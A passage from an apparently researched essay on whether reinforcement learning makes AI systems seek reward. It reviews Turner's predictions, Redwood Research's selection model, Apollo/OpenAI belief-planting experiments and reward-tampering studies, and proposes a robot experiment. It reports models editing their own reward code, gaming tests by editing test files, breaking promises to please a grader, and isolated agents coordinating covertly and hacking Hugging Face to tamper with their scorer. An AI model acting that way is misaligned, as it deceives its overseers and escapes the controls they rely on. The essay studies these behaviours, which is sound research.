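Most measurements of reward-seeking come from language models, which developers mostly train with score-function updates. These measurements show how much reward-seeking appears without a critic's gradient, but not what that gradient adds.

### Turner's later defence

By 2025, language models were cheating on coding tests so often that people asked Turner whether his 2022 essay had been wrong. He replied that people use "reward hacking" both for specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into the code, and for reward optimization, such as overwriting the program that computes the reward. His essay had predicted only that trained systems would not mainly optimize reward, and he thought almost all the observed cheating was specification gaming.

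As evidence, he cited *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. They trained Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. By Turner's count, Claude did this in 8 of 33,000 trials. The researchers reported 45 of 32,768 for the version trained on the whole series. Both rates are far below 1%, consistent with Turner's prediction.

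But a model can optimize reward without tampering with the code, by choosing each action because it expects that action to score well. Turner wrote that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, since different motives can lead to the same action. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. If it writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X", it may mean that it wants to do well, or it may be repeating how its training text describes AI systems. It might also want reward as a means to some other goal, whereas Turner's prediction concerns only a model that wants reward for its own sake.

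Turner became less confident than he had been in 2022. Language models are trained on many descriptions of smart AIs that chase reward, and they may come to act out that role. He also dropped his argument that reinforcement learning starts before a system knows anything about reward. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer on its own.

A system would refute Turner's first prediction if it chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time and tried to influence the reward signal, as long as this behaviour didn't come from instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so. To refute his second prediction, a critic would have to show that reinforcement learning itself caused the behaviour, for instance by replicating it in a model that had never read about AI. Neither prediction specifies an update rule, so a robot trained with DDPG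 could refute the first one just as a language model could.

### Which motives training could favour

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, treat reinforcement learning as selection among the computations in a network. A computation gains influence if the actions it promotes lead training to strengthen it. They judge a possible motive using a causal diagram that runs from the AI's actions, through test results and reward, to the motive's influence once the AI is deployed. They think reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could plausibly produce.

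In this model, several very different motives do equally well. Mallen and Shlegeris call an AI a fitness-seeker if it pursues reward, or something else that closely determines whether training strengthens it. A schemer instead wants long-term power and seeks high reward only to survive training. An AI might also have a patchwork of narrow motives, perhaps one for each kind of reward function its developers use, that together earn as much reward as possible.

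This keeps part of Christiano's argument, since motives that earn more reward have an advantage. But reward doesn't favor one motive over another when both earn the same amount, so Mallen and Shlegeris turn to other influences, such as how simple a motive is and how the AI behaved before reinforcement learning. They also doubt that training will reach the highest possible reward. Many current AIs probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, Mallen adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

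Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, distinguishes an AI that seeks reward over a whole episode from one that seeks only a high return on its current action. Basic policy-gradient updates scale with return, so return is a more direct cause of selection than reward. For most language models this distinction makes no difference, because they get a single reward at the end, which gives every action the same return.

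The same reasoning can be applied to DDPG, where return affects the actor's weights only through the critic's estimate. At any one step, training would favor a policy that pursued high estimates over one that pursued return wherever the two disagreed. Refitting the critic would remove this bias as the estimates approached the true return. Mallen and Shlegeris assume an idealized form of policy-gradient training in which reward alone explains selection, so their diagram does not include a critic's errors.

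Redwood Research suggests that developers could look for reward-seekers with "honest tests", which give an AI real control over its own training in an isolated setting to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wants reward in the current episode should do so even if its developers then decide not to deploy it, while one that wants to stay in use should refuse. The test works only if the AI believes the offer is real, and training against bad results could teach it to doubt that.

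### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test so far comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. This definition is broader than Turner's because it includes models that want the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

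Normally, the grader rewards what users and developers want, so a model that tries to please the grader acts like one that tries to help. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is seeking the grader's approval.

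The researchers considered stating the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model might not believe it or might recognize a test. They also had to include a rival preference, because in early experiments that described only one party's preference, models assumed that the others shared it, so a change in style didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues chose coding styles that make no difference to whether the program works, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured the gap between the two copies in log-odds:

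gap = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₂/(1 − p₂)].

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers that style, and p₂ is how often it uses the same style when it believes the grader prefers the alternative. A positive gap means the model uses a style more often when it believes the grader prefers it. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a model already uses one style almost all the time.

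To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

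They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. It clearly grew on two of their four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then needed it to finish its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

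| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. A model that cared only about finishing the task, or only about honesty, would have acted the same way in both conditions. The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader would reward.

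The 87% is above Turner's threshold of 70%, but it doesn't measure the choice he described, because breaking the promise got the model both the reward it expected and the finished task. The condition in which the model believed the grader rewarded honesty comes closer. There the model kept its promise 91% of the time and so gave up the task. But a model may also keep promises for their own sake, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading about honesty made the models more honest in general. These tests also didn't measure attempts to change the reward signal, which Turner requires too.

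Even so, this is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than cheating on tests is. A model can learn a trick such as skipping difficult tests without any idea of a grader. In this experiment, the invented documents described what the grader and OpenAI's leadership each wanted, and the late checkpoint's behaviour mostly followed the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work by Højmark and colleagues, gives an example where the model abandons the user's request. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 because stray text showed that a grader rewarded even numbers.

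Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences. Redwood Research trained two models on coding tasks scored only by tests, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. When the grader preferred a particular way of building lists, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward it by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version by 86. The original Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points and its cheating version by 15. Neither set of invented documents mentioned editing tests.

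Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that reward-seeking rises during training comes from one run of one family of models, and mostly from short, simple tasks. Their method also depends on the models accepting false beliefs, and more capable models may notice that the beliefs were planted. Højmark and colleagues expect outcome-based reinforcement learning to be the main cause of reward-seeking because pleasing the grader works under almost any reward. Their argument doesn't depend on a critic's gradient, and since o3 produces text, its developers presumably used score-function updates.

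### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer-security skills broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part. Together they looked for a general way to fool or tamper with the automated scorer of the benchmark they were taking. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

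According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), investigator Ajeya Cotra said that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers and turned to the scoring system. The agents believed that a second check would disqualify them for taking a shortcut. But OpenAI's internal scorer had no such check, and the effort didn't improve their scores, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*.

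Specification gaming explains this less well than it explains cheating on a coding test, because the agents were working on the scorer itself. But the behavior doesn't fit a simple reward-seeker either. METR found that some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the group. An agent that wanted only its own reward in the current episode would have had no reason to do that.

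The investigators did not measure how often the agents would choose a high score over the task, so their findings don't settle Turner's prediction. They also used AI to go through the many messages and, as iTnews notes, attached heavy caveats to their conclusions. The incident matters to the dispute over critics because these were language-model agents, so if their interest in the scorer came from training, it probably came from score-function updates.

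### Tampering in simulated environments

In games and simulations, experimenters can add an action that tampers with reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) did this with agents whose reward depended on keeping a set of internal needs satisfied. In DoorKey, a puzzle in which the agent must use a key to get through a door, the agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs. When they could also press a button that reset their needs, they solved it in 2 of 80. In a second puzzle, the count fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20, where the experimenters had expected 6 successes.

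According to *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a follow-up from the same project, the agents learned with PPO, and solving the task was still the best policy under their reward. So the agents got a reward without doing the task, but earned less than they could have. This fits the distinction between "optimized for reward" and "optimal for reward", and Turner's view that an agent that keeps pressing a reward button will learn to press it. The result doesn't show whether these agents would look for other ways to get reward in a different environment.

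The closest test of pathwise training is the hidden-button experiment in which TD3 learned to exploit a false reward. Opryshko and colleagues also gave a simulated walking robot a faulty sensor. The robot received a bonus of ten times the contact force if it moved fast enough and hit the ground hard enough. TD3 trained with this bonus did worse than TD3 trained without it when both were scored without the bonus.

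An actor trained through a critic's gradient can therefore learn to collect a false reward at the expense of its task. But PPO agents did the same in the puzzles, and the environments and rewards differed too much to compare the two kinds of agent fairly. Also, once TD3's critic has learned about the bonus, it favours the same behaviour as the reward, so the test can't show which of the two the actor follows.

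An older experiment crudely separates the influence of the reward from that of the critic. *The problem with DDPG* (2019) reports training ten DDPG agents in an environment that never gives any reward, so a perfect critic would rate every action at zero. The critic's estimates wavered briefly and then settled, but by then each actor had drifted to outputting either the largest or the smallest possible action in every state. Since there was no reward to follow, the critic's early errors must have moved the actors.

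This is good evidence that critic error can shape a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy pursues high estimates. In another run, which had a reward, the critic had learned to rate some actions highly, but the actor still output its largest action everywhere. It got stuck because it followed the local slope of the critic's estimates, whereas an actor that searched for high estimates would have found the highly rated actions.

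PPO can leave an even larger gap between the actor and the critic. Langosco and colleagues found that these two networks had learned different goals in their CoinRun agent. Apparently no published test has given an agent trained through a critic's gradient a choice among reward, the task and an option that its critic overrates.

### An experiment that could decide the question

Such a test could use the can-carrying robot's three-way choice between the reward button, an unrewarded delivery and the empty stretch of corridor that the critic overrates. The experimenters would train two copies of the same actor, one with pathwise updates and one with score-function updates that use the critic's output as the multiplier.

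Both copies should learn from the same critic. This is difficult in long tasks because the critic's targets depend on what the actor would do next, so two actors soon end up with different critics. If every choice ends the episode, the target is just the recorded reward, so the experimenters can train one critic on one set of records and use it for both actors. To control the critic's error, they could add a fixed amount to its estimate for the empty stretch.

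The noise in the updates would also have to be similar. If the critic's slope is 0.65 and the policy's standard deviation is 0.1, a single score-function estimate of the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.92, even with a good baseline. Averaging 100 sampled actions in each state would reduce this to about 0.09. The extra samples require more evaluations of the critic but no more time with the robot.

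The test would use two kinds of training. In the first, deliveries always earn a reward and the robot never sees the button. In the second, only some deliveries earn a reward, a light shows whether they do, and the records include rewarded button presses. The experimenters would then freeze the robot's weights and offer it all three options, in rooms like those in training and in new ones. In the new rooms, a lever or a file that holds the score might replace the button, so the test covers the varied situations Turner asks for.

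| Position | Deliveries always paid in training | Some unpaid deliveries and paid button presses | Difference between the update rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's 2022 argument | Both actors deliver the can | Both may learn to press the button | None predicted |
| Christiano's selection argument | Training doesn't favour the button over the can | Both press the button | None predicted |
| The critic's gradient makes its output the goal | The pathwise actor drives to the empty stretch | The pathwise actor drives to the empty stretch | Large, even in new rooms |
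| The two updates agree on average | Both drive to the empty stretch in familiar rooms | The same, as long as the critic overrates it | None on average |

The table applies Turner's and Christiano's arguments to a case that neither of them discussed. Turner's argument doesn't cover overrated options, so the empty stretch could lead both actors away from the can without refuting his claim about reward. For new rooms, the derivation in which the two updates agree on average implies only that the update rule should make little difference. If pathwise actors consistently chose the overrated option in new rooms and score-function actors didn't, that would be strong evidence for the position in the third row.

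Training a third actor on sampled returns, without a critic, would help explain the results. If it delivered the can while the other two drove to the empty stretch, the cause would be the learned critic rather than the way its signal reached the actor.

Longer tasks would need a different way to control critic error. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), a common family of methods computes the estimate from several critics as

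estimate = average − β × spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. With two critics, β = 1 gives the smaller estimate, as in TD3, and β = 0 gives the average. Lowering β should therefore make overestimation worse. The experimenters could check this by comparing the estimates with the returns from fresh episodes, as Fujimoto and colleagues did, and then see whether the actor's choices change with the error.

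Experiments comparing score-function and pathwise actors would also need many training runs, since each run gives one trained policy. If score-function actors pressed the button in 50% of runs and pathwise actors in 70%, it would take about 93 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 20 runs per setting in *Satisfied, Not Solving* were enough because tampering almost eliminated success, but 20 would probably be too few to detect a difference of this size.
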